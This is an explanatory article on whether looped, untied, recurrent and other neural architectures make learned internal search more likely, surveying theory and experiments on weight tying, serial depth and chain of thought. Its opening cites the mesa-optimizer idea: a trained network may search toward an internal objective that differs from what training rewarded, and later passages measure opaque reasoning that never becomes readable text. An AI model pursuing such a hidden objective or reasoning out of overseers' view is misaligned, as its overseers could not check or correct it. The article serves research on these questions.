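# Do some neural architectures favour internal search more than others?

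## What internal search is and how an architecture can favour it

Internal search is a process in which a neural network generates candidate answers to a problem, evaluates them and selects among them, entirely within the computation between its input and output. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training, nearly always by some form of gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps until the outputs score well on a set of examples. Nobody writes the algorithm that the trained network runs. A network trained to solve mazes may learn to search, or it may learn rules of thumb that work on most of the training mazes.

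Engineers fix the architecture before training: the number of layers, where the same weights are used more than once, and the routes by which information can travel. The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, passes its input once through a stack of different layers. Other designs send the input through the same layers repeatedly, or read it piece by piece while carrying a memory forward. People who want networks to solve larger problems than any in the training set care whether such differences make training more likely to produce a network that searches. So do people who worry about what such a network might be searching for.

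### Search, pattern recognition and refinement

The definition of internal search comes from the AI safety literature. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A network that meets this definition as a result of training is called a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*). Its internal objective may differ from the one that training rewarded.

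This definition depends on a system's internal structure, so good results alone don't show that a system searches. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm, and its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues take the same view of image classifiers in general. A classifier uses rules tuned by gradient descent to turn a picture's features into a label, so any search took place during training. This kind of pattern recognition is enough for some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, where simple rules give perfect play. For chess and Go, the best programs of the time ran an explicit tree search, written by engineers, on top of learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that search helps in such games because the positions branch so widely that most of them are new.

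*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes clear cases of search as processes that generate candidates, evaluate them and use the evaluations to refine the space of solutions. Narrowing many possibilities down to one is not enough, since an image classifier also does this when it reduces a vast space of pictures, layer by layer, to a single class. If the space holds 2ᴺ candidates and the process ends with one, it has done N bits of optimization. The candidates need not be complete answers. A chess player may search over threats to parry before considering any particular move, and a network could do something similar in an internal vocabulary that observers would not immediately recognise. It is therefore hard to say exactly what counts as search, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists.

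Refining a single candidate is close to that boundary. A network can form a first guess in its early layers and improve it in every later one without ever representing an alternative. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews a formal version of this idea, unrolled optimization, in which each layer takes one step towards the minimum of some latent objective function. Gradient descent similarly improves a single candidate, and NicholasKees and janus list it among the processes that only some people would call search. The narrower usage, which requires a choice among several candidates, is useful in practice because an experimenter can look for the rejected ones.

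A language model can also search in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out as text before it answers. In one experiment in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another. The text records the places already visited, so the network only has to supply the next one. Internal search keeps its record in hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Reasoning that never becomes text is usually called latent reasoning. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the capacity of one written token (a word or piece of a word) at about 15 bits and that of a hidden state with 2,560 entries at about 41,000 bits. A model can also combine written and internal search. Saparov and colleagues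 note that it may have to search within a single pass through the network to avoid writing a wrong next step.

### What an architecture can compute and what training finds

Expressivity is what an architecture could compute with some setting of its weights, and learnability is whether training reaches such a setting from a random start with the data and time available. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of expressivity without learnability. They trained two-layer transformers to predict which nodes of a 20-node random graph are connected. The networks got almost every new graph of this kind entirely right, but almost none of the graphs that consisted of two separate ten-node chains. Two-layer transformers seem expressive enough to handle these chains. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer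 with L layers can solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ hops apart, so two layers can cover nine hops, the full length of a ten-node chain. Training had instead favoured a heuristic based on how many edges each node has.

Inductive bias is whatever makes training produce one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Two networks that fit the same data can compute differently because the data fix the outputs for only a finite set of inputs, and many algorithms that agree on those inputs disagree elsewhere. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five variants of one four-layer transformer on the same graph problems. Several reached similarly high accuracy within the training range, but some relied on local features of the graph, while others had internal states that tracked an outward spread from the starting node.

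In the extreme case, an architecture can rule out search entirely. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a table that stores the answer to every input separately will never search, however long it is trained. Practical architectures are far more flexible, and expressivity distinguishes them less than one might expect. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, point out that a transformer that repeats its layers a fixed number of times is a special case of an ordinary transformer of the same total depth, since the ordinary one can give several layers identical weights. Repetition therefore adds nothing to what a network can compute at equal depth, so if it makes search more likely, it must do so through learnability or inductive bias.

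### The architectures and what they repeat

A transformer keeps a hidden state for each input token. Each layer updates these states using attention, which lets each position draw on the states at other positions. In the rules below, h stands for the whole row of hidden states, xᵢ for the input at position i, zᵢ for the last layer's hidden state at position i, and s for a fixed-size memory. Training determines the functions f and g.

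| Architecture | Update rule | What the index counts |
|---|---|---|
| Untied transformer | hₖ = gₖ(hₖ₋₁) | layers, each with its own weights |
| Looped transformer | hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁) | passes through one shared block |
| Adaptive-depth network | hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁) until p₁ + … + pₜ > τ | passes, up to a stopping point that depends on the input |
| Recurrent network | sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) | tokens |
| State-space model | sᵢ = Aᵢsᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ | tokens |
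| Hidden-state feedback | xᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ | extra positions, each a full pass through all layers |

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, feeds the output of a block of layers back to the start of the same block, a design that goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. This reuse of parameters is called weight tying, and an ordinary transformer, which doesn't do it, is called untied. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) also add a small learned vector that marks the number of the pass. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) distinguishes three designs: looping the entire stack, looping each layer several times before moving on to the next, and looping only the middle of the network, between layers that act once.

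An adaptive-depth network is typically a looped network with a stopping rule. In the Universal Transformer, each pass produces a halting score, and the loop ends when the scores add up to more than a threshold. Other designs in the survey by Zhu and colleagues stop when a further pass would hardly change the hidden state.

A recurrent network reads tokens in order and updates its memory with each one. A state-space model does the same with a linear update; in Mamba, a prominent example, the update's coefficients vary with the current input. Both must store what they have read in a fixed-size state. An ordinary transformer instead keeps a record of every earlier token, which it accesses through attention, so its memory grows with the input. Hidden-state feedback is a modification of the transformer, and its prototype is a system named Coconut. The modified model uses its final hidden state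 directly as the next input, where a language model would normally turn that state into a word. Cheng and Zhang's networks do this at six positions between the question and the answer.

Recurrence over tokens and recurrence over depth are easy to confuse because both apply the same weights repeatedly. Zhu and colleagues call the first horizontal and the second vertical. A looped transformer, which recurs over depth, can use the entire input at every pass, and the number of passes need not depend on the input's length. A recurrent network takes one step per token, so it needs more tokens to take more steps, and at step i it has not yet received the tokens after i. According to *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026), vertical computation deepens the processing at each position, while horizontal computation lets the processing at one position influence the next through the hidden state as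 well as through the words produced. Hidden-state feedback combines features of both. It passes information from token to token, but each step takes a vector from the top layer and feeds it back in at the bottom, so every step lengthens the chain of dependent operations by the full depth of the network.

Written and looped reasoning also differ in compute and memory. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) compares T tokens of written reasoning in a network of N layers with T passes through a single shared block. The written version needs on the order of T × N sequential layer evaluations, and its stored record grows with T. The looped version needs on the order of T sequential evaluations, and its memory does not grow with T.

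Effective depth is the number of layer applications in one forward pass, counting repeats. For a block of L layers that runs T times, it is L × T, plus any layers that run once before or after the loop. Sesodia and colleagues compare a four-layer block that runs eight times with an untied 32-layer transformer. Both have an effective depth of 32, but the looped network has 3.2 million parameters and the untied one has 25.7 million. Anyone testing looping must therefore choose what to hold equal. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compares each looped network with a shallower ordinary network that has the same number of parameters, and with an ordinary network of the same effective depth, which has several times as many parameters. Beating the shallower network may show only that depth helps, so we need the comparison at equal effective depth to learn about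 weight tying itself.

### An eight-hop graph problem

A small puzzle, much like those that Saparov and colleagues and Cheng and Zhang gave to their networks, makes the alternatives concrete. It uses a directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way edges. The start is node 0, and a path of eight hops leads from it to the goal:

0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8

A distractor branch, 2 → x → y, leaves the path at node 2 and ends at y. The wrong candidate, w, has two incoming edges, u → w and v → w, but no path from node 0 reaches u or v. The network receives the twelve edges in random order, with node names that carry no information, and must pick which candidate, 8 or w, can be reached from node 0.

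The quickest method ignores node 0 and chooses the candidate with fewer incoming edges. Node 8 has one and w has two, so this method gives the correct answer, 8. The edge count is a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the answer without the intended computation. Cheng and Zhang found that a standard way of generating such puzzles tends to give the correct candidate fewer incoming edges, and they used edits to the graph to expose the shortcut. If the edge v → w is redirected to node 8, node 8 has two incoming edges and w has one. The path from node 0 is still there and the right answer is still 8, but the shortcut yields w.

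A slower method expands outward one hop per step. Let Fₖ be the set of nodes reachable from node 0 by a path of exactly k edges. Then F₀ = {0}, and Fₖ₊₁ contains every node with an incoming edge from a member of Fₖ. From F₁ onward the sets are {1}, {2}, {3, x}, {4, y}, {5}, {6}, {7}, {8}. The third step produces two candidates. By the fifth, the distractor branch is gone because y has no outgoing edges, and at the eighth the goal appears. This is search in the full sense, because the method generates nodes by applying the same rule at all eight steps, evaluates them by comparing them with 8 and w, and selects the one that matches.

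Joining known paths is faster. Suppose every node has a list of nodes it can reach, which at first contains only its direct successors. At each step, every node adds to its list the lists of all the nodes on it. After one step the lists extend two hops, so node 0's list includes node 2 and node 2's list includes node 4. After two steps they extend four hops, so node 0's list includes node 4 and node 4's list includes node 8. The third step joins those two stretches and adds node 8 to node 0's list, so reaching it takes three steps instead of eight. However, all fourteen nodes need lists, including those that turn out to be irrelevant.

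Saparov and colleagues call this method path merging and propose that their small transformers learned it. The method depends on attention. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) note in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* that a transformer can pass messages between nodes that no edge joins, which is why node 0 can draw on node 4's list.

In either kind of search, each step needs the result of the one before. A network with room for only four dependent steps could therefore reach node 8 by joining paths but not hop by hop. (One step may take several layers.) A looped transformer could store the rule once, in its block, and apply it at every pass. An untied transformer has to learn a separate copy in each part of the stack that applies the rule. NicholasKees and janus expect this handicap for any subroutine that a search uses repeatedly. A recurrent network that reads the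 shuffled edges once may receive 7 → 8 long before 0 → 1, and must keep 7 → 8 in memory until it is useful.

Researchers disagree about what leads a network to learn one of these methods over another. One view is that weight sharing is the deciding factor, because reusing one block at every pass favours a rule that works at every step. Another is that serial depth is, because a network can search if and only if it has enough dependent steps, whether or not its weights repeat. A third is that training is, because the data and the objective determine whether counting edges works as well as following them.

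## The view that reusing the same weights favours iterative algorithms

Search repeats the same operation. In the eight-hop puzzle, a network that searches hop by hop applies one rule eight times. An untied transformer needs a copy of that rule in every layer that applies it, and gradient descent has to learn each copy separately, because updating layer 3's weights doesn't change layer 4's. A looped transformer reuses the same weights, so the rule has to be learned only once.

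The argument also assumes that training tends to find simple solutions, meaning those that use few of the network's weights. Suppose the rule takes r weights and the shortcut of counting edges takes s. Eight steps of search then take r weights in the looped network and 8r in the untied one. If s is between r and 8r, the same bias towards simplicity leads to search in the looped network and to the shortcut in the untied one, even though both were trained on the same data. On this view, untied networks could still learn to search, but they would need more weights to do it.

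*The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) argues that an ordinary transformer carrying out a sequence of operations learns successive ones in successive layers. If the training examples contain only some orderings, each layer learns only the operations that appeared at its position in the sequence, and the network cannot recombine them freely. Sharing weights makes every operation available at every step, although one block then has to hold everything the network has learned. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021), sharing weights across layers raised the average accuracy of nearly every model. On a test built from string operations such as copying and reversing, a model with shared weights scored 0.83 on new combinations, compared with 0.72 for a much larger ordinary transformer in earlier work.

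There is also evidence of the copies themselves. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an untied eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-step questions of the form "Barack's wife was born in …". They then used activation patching, which replaces hidden states with those of another run to test what the model uses. The lower layers looked up the first fact, and the upper layers looked up the second from a copy of their own. That copy contained only facts that had served as a second step during training. On questions built from facts that the network had seen only singly, accuracy stayed at zero through two million training steps. (In a controlled test by Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, a looped model learned to answer such questions and an untied one of equal depth did not.)

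The experiment also supports the premise about simplicity. The network first memorised the answers and only much later began to chain facts, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Memorising requires more storage with each two-step answer in the training set, while chaining never needs more than two copies of the facts. As expected from this difference, the switch came sooner when Wang and colleagues raised the proportion of two-step answers or strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

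### Comparing candidates at a single token position

A related argument is that a model choosing the best of several options needs a separate copy of its evaluation circuit for each option if it does all the scoring in the hidden state at one token position. Each layer applies its weights there once, to one vector, so the model cannot send several options through the same circuit. It can avoid this duplication by scoring each option where it appears in the text and comparing the scores afterwards, because a layer applies the same weights at every token. A looped transformer could in principle also reuse one circuit at a single position by scoring one option per pass.

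An informal experiment tested for the difference in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two OpenAI models now long out of date. The models had to choose the pair with the highest value from a list. Each pair looked like (2, [3, 2, 1]), and its value was the digit at the given index, counting from zero, so the value here is 1. When the instructions came after the list and the models could answer only with a letter, both failed. They could hardly have worked out the values before seeing the instructions, so they had to do the whole search in the last few positions. With the instructions first, GPT-4-turbo did substantially better, but GPT-3.5-turbo still failed. Both did best when they wrote out their reasoning.

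This fits the argument only loosely, because GPT-4-turbo had nearly as much trouble finding the value of a single pair when the instructions came last. The obstacle may therefore have been evaluation rather than the number of copies. The experiment took a day and used barely tuned prompts. It is mainly interesting as an early attempt to make a claim about inductive bias measurable.

### Looped and untied models at equal effective depth

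The best-known evidence comes from Saunshi and colleagues, who began with three artificial tasks. In the first, the network had to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers. In the second, called p-hop induction, it had to start from a letter in a string, jump back to an earlier occurrence of that letter, move to the letter that followed, and repeat this p times. In the third, it had to work through chains of arithmetic assignments to variables, modelled on school mathematics problems.

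On 32 numbers, a single layer scored 0%, the same layer looped twelve times scored 99.6%, and an untied twelve-layer network scored 100%. With 32 hops, one layer scored 49.0%, one layer looped six times scored 99.5%, and six untied layers scored 99.6%. On the arithmetic chains, one layer looped eight times and eight untied layers both scored 73.2%. The looped layer therefore matched or nearly matched an untied network of the same depth while using a fraction of the parameters. But it never did better, and similar scores at equal depth are also what one would expect if only the number of serial steps mattered.

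The results from language models are more informative. Saunshi and colleagues trained an ordinary 24-layer model with a billion parameters and several looped models with the same effective depth, all on the same 250 billion tokens of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns give average scores.

| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
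|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 untied layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 untied layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 4 layers, looped six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 untied layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

The reasoning primitives are small puzzles that mostly involve following variable assignments, such as a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b, d = ?. On these puzzles, the four-layer looped model beat the 24-layer model despite having a sixth as many parameters in its layers, although it was much worse at predicting text and recalling facts. The weight-reuse argument predicts this pattern, because facts must be stored in parameters, which an untied model has more of, while following a chain of assignments requires applying one operation repeatedly. Looping saves parameters but not computation,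 since looping a model N times multiplies its training compute by about N, as Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Loop the Loopies!*.

A looped model might look good at reasoning only because it is bad at everything else, so Saunshi and colleagues also compared looped and untied models at equal perplexity, at successive points in training. The two kinds of model did equally well on questions answered from memory, but the looped models did better on maths problems and questions about a given text.

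They then tried to get the benefit without the loop by training an untied 24-layer model with a penalty that pulled the weights of each four-layer block towards those of the next. Neighbouring blocks reached a cosine similarity of about 0.98 (identical directions would give 1). Perplexity hardly changed, at 7.38, while the score on maths problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and the score on reasoning primitives from 47.5 to 57.2. With a tenth of the penalty, the primitives score fell to 42.5. So the bias does not require exact tying, but it seems to need nearly identical blocks. They call the cause of the bias "still an open question".

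### How loops can stand in for written steps

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped transformer can reproduce a chain of thought without writing it. Writing a chain of thought is already a loop, because the model runs all its layers, adds one token to the text, and runs the layers again. For any transformer of L layers that answers after m written steps, on inputs of a fixed length, there is a looped transformer that gives the same answer after m passes. Its repeated block has only a constant number of layers more than L, and its hidden states are somewhat wider.

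The looped version receives the question followed by m blank positions. A counter in the hidden states records the pass number, and the block uses it to freeze the positions it has already filled. Attention copies the result at the last filled position to the next blank. The feed-forward layers turn that result into the token the original model would have written, then turn the token back into an input vector. Each pass thus simulates one written step. The construction is wasteful because a looped model can usefully update all its positions at once.

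The theorem is about expressivity, so it does not show that tying weights has an advantage over an untied stack of the same depth. Another theorem in the paper weakens the intuition that a loop has to repeat one operation, because a single looped layer can imitate a stack of R different layers if it is wide enough to hold all R and select the right one at each pass. Repeating one operation then only has the advantage of needing less capacity, which matters when the block is small or when training favours solutions that use less capacity.

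### Learning an iterative solver

Some researchers have looked for a specific algorithm inside looped networks. They usually use linear regression as the task. The network receives in its input example pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden rule y = w·x, and it must predict y for a new x. A direct solution requires inverting a matrix, which is hard for a transformer. Gradient descent needs only repeated multiplications, so it suits a loop.

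*Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares one looped layer, with 0.79 million parameters, with an untied twelve-layer network that has 9.48 million. On this task, the looped layer needed more serial steps to match the larger network. It did so when trained with 20 passes, but performed worse with twelve, which gave it the same effective depth as the larger network.

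Yang and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers or regressors that read a quantity from hidden states. In the looped network, the best-fitting w became easier to read with every pass. In the untied one it was clearest around the tenth layer and then faded. That looks like steady refinement of one estimate. However, the looped network did worse than the untied one when the test inputs were three times as large as those in training, and Yang and colleagues concluded that it had not found an algorithm that works for any input distribution. (Gradient descent with a fixed step size can also break down on rescaled inputs, so this failure alone doesn't settle what the network had learned.)

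For a simplified network there is a proof. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, studied a looped layer with linear attention and most of its weights fixed at zero. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by the same factor, so that after L passes

error = (I − ΣA)ᴸ × initial error,

where Σ describes the spread of the inputs and A is the matrix that training adjusts. They proved that the best weights carry out exactly L steps of gradient descent, with A close to the inverse of the typical Σ. They also proved, for inputs that spread equally in all directions, that an idealised form of training gets close to these weights, because the gradient cannot vanish while the loss is still large. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) later pointed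 out that the guaranteed error was no better than that of a single step, and proved a tighter bound under which looping does help. This is a result about learnability, which is rare in the field. It leaves the untied case open, though, and in the accompanying experiments untied stacks reached about the same loss.

Networks with the same training loss can still have learned different solutions, as *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) showed. In an untied stack each layer has its own A, so the error is a product of different factors. Take two layers and inputs whose spread is a single number s, equal to 1 or 8 in training. The untied stack can use the factors (1 − s) and (1 − s/8), whose product is zero at both training values. At s = 4.5 the product is about −1.5, so the error is larger than if the network had done nothing. The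 looped network has to use (1 − as)², so it fits the training data less well. Its best choice, a = 3/17, leaves 68% of the error at s = 1, 17% at s = 8, and no more than 68% anywhere in between.

They proved that an untied stack can fit its training data perfectly while its error on slightly different data grows exponentially with depth. The looped network stays accurate on such data if its training data include enough widely spread inputs. The proof shows that these untied solutions exist, not that training finds them. In their experiments, trained looped networks were more accurate on the different data, most clearly when the training problems were least varied. The proof is the best theoretical support for the view that tying weights changes which solution a network learns.

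### Models grown by copying layers

Depth growing, a different way of training, produces a similar bias without tying weights. It trains a shallow model for a while, inserts copies of the model's middle layers, and continues training, so the copies' weights can diverge. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) introduced a version called MIDAS, found that it helped with reasoning, and conjectured a link to looping. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) tested the link in *From Growing to Looping*, using models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

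At the larger size, where every model had 24 effective layers, the ordinary model scored 34.6% on reasoning primitives. MIDAS scored 40.9% and a variant called LIDAS 48.0%, with about 80% of the training compute. A twelve-layer model looped twice scored 41.2%, but a four-layer model looped six times scored only 33.8%. On maths word problems, the ordinary model scored 13.6%, LIDAS 18.2% and the model looped twice 3.3%. This last figure conflicts with the gain Saunshi and colleagues found for the same loop on different training text. Kapl and colleagues trained every model with the ordinary model's settings, which may have held back the looped and grown models.

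The grown and looped models resembled each other internally. Both relied more on their late layers than the ordinary model did. In both, the contribution of attention rose and fell in a cycle of four layers, the size of the copied or looped block. Although the grown models had never run in a loop, repeating a four-layer block in the middle of one raised its accuracy on a copying task by up to a factor of two. The same change rarely helped the ordinary model.

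Tying therefore cannot be necessary for the bias, since every layer of a grown model has its own weights. A weaker form of the argument about copies still applies, because growing also spares gradient descent from learning the same operation many times. The operation is learned in a shallow model and then copied. On this reading, the bias depends on how easily a network can come to repeat an operation, and tying is one way to make that easier. But growing also changes the order in which a network learns and how it uses its late layers, and either change might account for the gains. The similar internal patterns are a correlation and don't establish the cause.

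### Why scores are weak evidence about algorithms

Most of these comparisons measure accuracy, which can be the same for networks that compute differently, as with Cheng and Zhang's graph networks. Good reasoning scores are weakest as evidence of an iterative algorithm in the language models, because nobody knows which procedure produced the answers. Even a striking jump in generalization doesn't establish which algorithm a model uses. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a transformer with shared weights that has grokked a task does not necessarily reason through the circuit that is supposed to explain its success.

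The studies that examine networks' internal computation find that they refine a single estimate or simply iterate, which falls short of search in the narrower sense. Addition, p-hop induction and chains of assignments always have one correct next step, so a network can solve them without holding a candidate that it later rejects. In the eight-hop puzzle, by contrast, a network that searches outward has to follow the distractor branch for a while and then drop it. A preference for repeating an operation would make this kind of search easier to learn, but none of the experiments above tested whether looped networks do it.

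## The view that the number of serial steps decides

Looping may help simply because it gives a network more serial steps, rather than because the weights are shared. A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly, so it computes through more layers than an unlooped network with the same number of parameters. Search is a chain of steps that depend on one another, and on this view the number of such steps a network can perform determines how far it can search. Sharing weights is only a way to add steps without adding parameters. The results of Saunshi and colleagues on artificial tasks fit this view, because one layer looped twelve times scored almost the same as twelve separate layers. If the view is right, inductive bias adds little to the explanation, and two architectures of equal serial depth should behave alike.

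A fair comparison needs a way to count the steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break a network into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and measure the longest chain of them between one readable piece of text and the next. Adding up D numbers takes only about log₂ D operations in sequence, because a circuit can add many pairs at the same time. For a transformer with L layers, T tokens and hidden states of D entries, the depth is on the order of L(log T + log D). For a recurrent network it is on the order of (L + T) log D, so a longer input adds far more serial depth there than in a transformer. (Many state-space models benefit less, because a parallel algorithm can compute their linear updates.)

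Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar measure to looped transformers. Like effective depth, this measure counts every pass in full, so weight tying does not change it.

### Why a transformer of fixed depth is limited

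Complexity theorists study serial steps with circuits, which are arrangements of simple gates without feedback. A circuit's size is the number of gates it contains, and its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so depth measures how long a computation takes when it has as many processors as it can use.

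TC⁰ and NC¹ are classes of problems that can be solved by certain kinds of circuits. In both, the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.

- For problems in TC⁰, circuits of constant depth are enough, however long the input. A gate may take any number of inputs and test whether at least k of them are 1.
- For problems in NC¹, the depth may grow in proportion to log n, but each gate takes at most two inputs.

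Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s is in TC⁰, since a single threshold gate can do it. Working out the combined effect of n successive shuffles of five objects is in NC¹, because a circuit can repeatedly combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, halving the number left each time. TC⁰ lies within NC¹. The shuffle problem is among the hardest in NC¹, in the sense that a constant-depth threshold circuit for it would make the two classes equal.

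Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰, assuming each number in the network has on the order of log n bits. A layer multiplies, compares and adds such numbers, and attention sums contributions from up to n positions. Threshold circuits can do all of this in constant depth, so a fixed number of layers also needs only constant depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher numerical precision than anyone uses in practice. Extra width doesn't let the transformer solve problems outside TC⁰ unless the width grows faster than every power of n.

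Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the transformer's main practical strength, which is that hardware can process all the tokens at once. This parallelism makes training on a massive scale possible, but it requires each layer to use few dependent steps. They suggest that any equally parallel architecture will face similar limits. However, the bound concerns sufficiently long inputs, so it doesn't rule out a real transformer solving a puzzle with 14 nodes.

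### Logarithmic depth is enough for graph connectivity

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied how much extra depth a transformer needs to overcome the limit. One problem they studied was graph connectivity, the general form of the eight-hop puzzle, which requires deciding whether a path leads from one given node to another. They proved that a transformer can solve it if its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes.

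Their construction keeps a table with one entry for each pair of nodes. After r rounds, Bᵣ(i, j) is true if a path of at most 2ʳ hops leads from i to j. The next round applies the rule

Bᵣ₊₁(i, j) is true if, for some node k, both Bᵣ(i, k) and Bᵣ(k, j) are true.

So the reach doubles with every round, as it does when a network solves the puzzle by joining paths. If one layer could carry out a round, six layers would cover 2⁶ = 64 hops.

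The actual construction needs two layers per round. The first checks every triple (i, k, j), and the second collects the results for each pair. Six of these layers therefore cover the puzzle's eight hops, and twelve cover 64 hops. Another 18 layers set up the table and read off the answer. The total for n nodes is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers are enough for any graph of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for about two billion. The network would run out of memory long before it reached two billion nodes, because the construction also needs a blank token for every triple, which means 2,744 blank tokens for the 14-node puzzle and about two million for 128 nodes.

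Each round of the method uses the same two layers, so a looped transformer can run it by repeating one small block. An untied transformer of equal depth can also run it, with a separate copy of those layers for each round, as the serial-depth view predicts.

Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether trained networks use the extra depth. They trained untied transformers to track shuffles of five objects and recorded the longest sequence on which the best run at each size stayed at least 95% accurate. According to their fitted line, doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. Going from 6 to 24 layers raised that length from roughly 23 shuffles to 310, while making a six-layer network eight times as wide raised it only from about 9 to 30. This is good evidence that serial depth can predict what trained networks achieve, at least for the best runs on one task.

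Most theorists believe that some problems computers can solve in polynomial time are inherently serial. If they are right, even a network whose depth grows as a power of log n will fail on the hardest polynomial-time problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these include planning in a Markov decision process, where an agent chooses a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. A network that had to plan optimally in large problems of this kind without writing anything down would need much more depth than connectivity requires.

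### Written steps and looped passes

A chain of thought adds serial steps because the model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially with the input length, a chain of thought can simulate any circuit of polynomial size, including circuits far too deep for TC⁰.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares chain of thought with looping. It represents a computation as a graph of operations, with an edge wherever one operation needs the result of another. A chain of thought performs the operations one by one, so the number of written steps grows with the size of the graph. In each pass, a looped transformer can perform every operation whose inputs are ready, so the number of passes grows only with the graph's depth. In the eight-hop puzzle, three rounds of doubling would fill in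 the 196-entry table, but writing out those entries would take a chain of thought hundreds of tokens. It would do better to search outward from node 0 and write down the ten nodes it reaches.

To run operations in parallel, the looped block in Xu and Sato's construction needs more parameters as the number of operations grows, whereas the written version does not. Each pass also recomputes the hidden states of the entire sequence. Xu and Sato argue that a pass still takes about as long as a written step, because generating one token leaves most of a modern chip idle.

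The difference is clearest when there are few steps. Looped transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, the class of threshold circuits whose depth grows with log n, when the number of passes is proportional to log n. A transformer that writes out the same number of steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, because a text that short, in a fixed vocabulary, has only polynomially many possible versions, and a constant-depth circuit can check all of them at once. A looped network passes on whole rows of hidden states, which have far too many possible values to check this way.

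Xu and Sato also trained both kinds of network. They taught the written version to follow explicit algorithms and gave some of the looped networks easier problems first. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | 4 passes | 8 passes | 8 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining shuffles | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
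| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Looping usually needed far fewer steps, although 64 written steps gave the best result on connectivity and edit distance.

Written reasoning has a different advantage, which is that it can use randomness. A language model normally samples each token, so it can try random candidates and use the results to estimate how many solutions a problem has. A looped transformer computes deterministically until it produces an output token. In a test of generating random valid colourings of a graph, the looped model mostly produced a small subset of them, while chain of thought sampled them more evenly. Saunshi and colleagues' theorem that loops can reproduce written reasoning doesn't conflict with this, because it covers only deterministic chains of thought.

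### Results that rest on unproved conjectures

Most claims about what an architecture cannot do depend on an unproved assumption, unlike the theorem that fixed-depth transformers lie within TC⁰ and the construction for connectivity.

| Claim | Conjecture it needs |
|---|---|
| A fixed-depth transformer cannot combine shuffles of five objects at every length | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| A fixed-depth transformer cannot solve directed graph connectivity at every size | TC⁰ ≠ NL (problems solvable nondeterministically in logarithmic memory) |
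| A logarithmic number of passes can do more than the same number of written steps | TC⁰ ≠ TC¹ |
| Depth that grows as a power of log n is not enough for every polynomial-time problem | NC ≠ P |
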